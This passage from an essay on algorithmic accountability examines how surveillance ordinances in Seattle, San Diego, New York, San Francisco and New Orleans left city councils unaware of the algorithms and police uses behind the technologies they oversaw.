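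Seattle's 2017 ordinance requires a department to describe what a technology does, how the department will use the data and which groups might be affected. The public can comment before the council votes. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) examined this process in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, along with the rules in five other cities. They found the detailed descriptions and public consultation useful for revealing unequal effects. But in notable cases, city employees did not realise that technologies covered by the ordinance relied on algorithms or machine learning.

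A council is unlikely to ask about a model's error rate if the report it receives describes only a camera. The employees were not necessarily hiding anything, since they were answering questions about surveillance. Young and her colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more finely between types of information system, and that departments use risk assessments that make the algorithms visible. The ordinance also covers only technology for observing or analysing what identifiable people do, so software that ranks applicants for housing, for example, could fall outside it.

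San Diego's city council approved a system in 2016 without understanding it. It agreed to install thousands of "smart" streetlights, mainly to save energy and collect traffic data. Residents generally did not learn until 2019 that many of the lights had cameras and that police were using the footage. The notice the council received had described a streetlight project. San Diego passed its own surveillance ordinance in 2022.

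New York's version requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology but does not require the council's approval. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had grouped distinct technologies under single policies and repeated much of the same general wording. A council member can learn very little from such a policy, even if it complies with the law.

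Councils also answer to majorities. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. The people police watch most closely are usually a minority of voters, much as the older workers are a minority in the warehouse.

A 2022 New Orleans ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in serious cases, and required them to report this use to the city council. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the reports to the council. If the police had also been required to tell people when an alert contributed to their arrest, dozens of defence lawyers would have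 had a chance to notice a practice that the council could not see from the reports it received.
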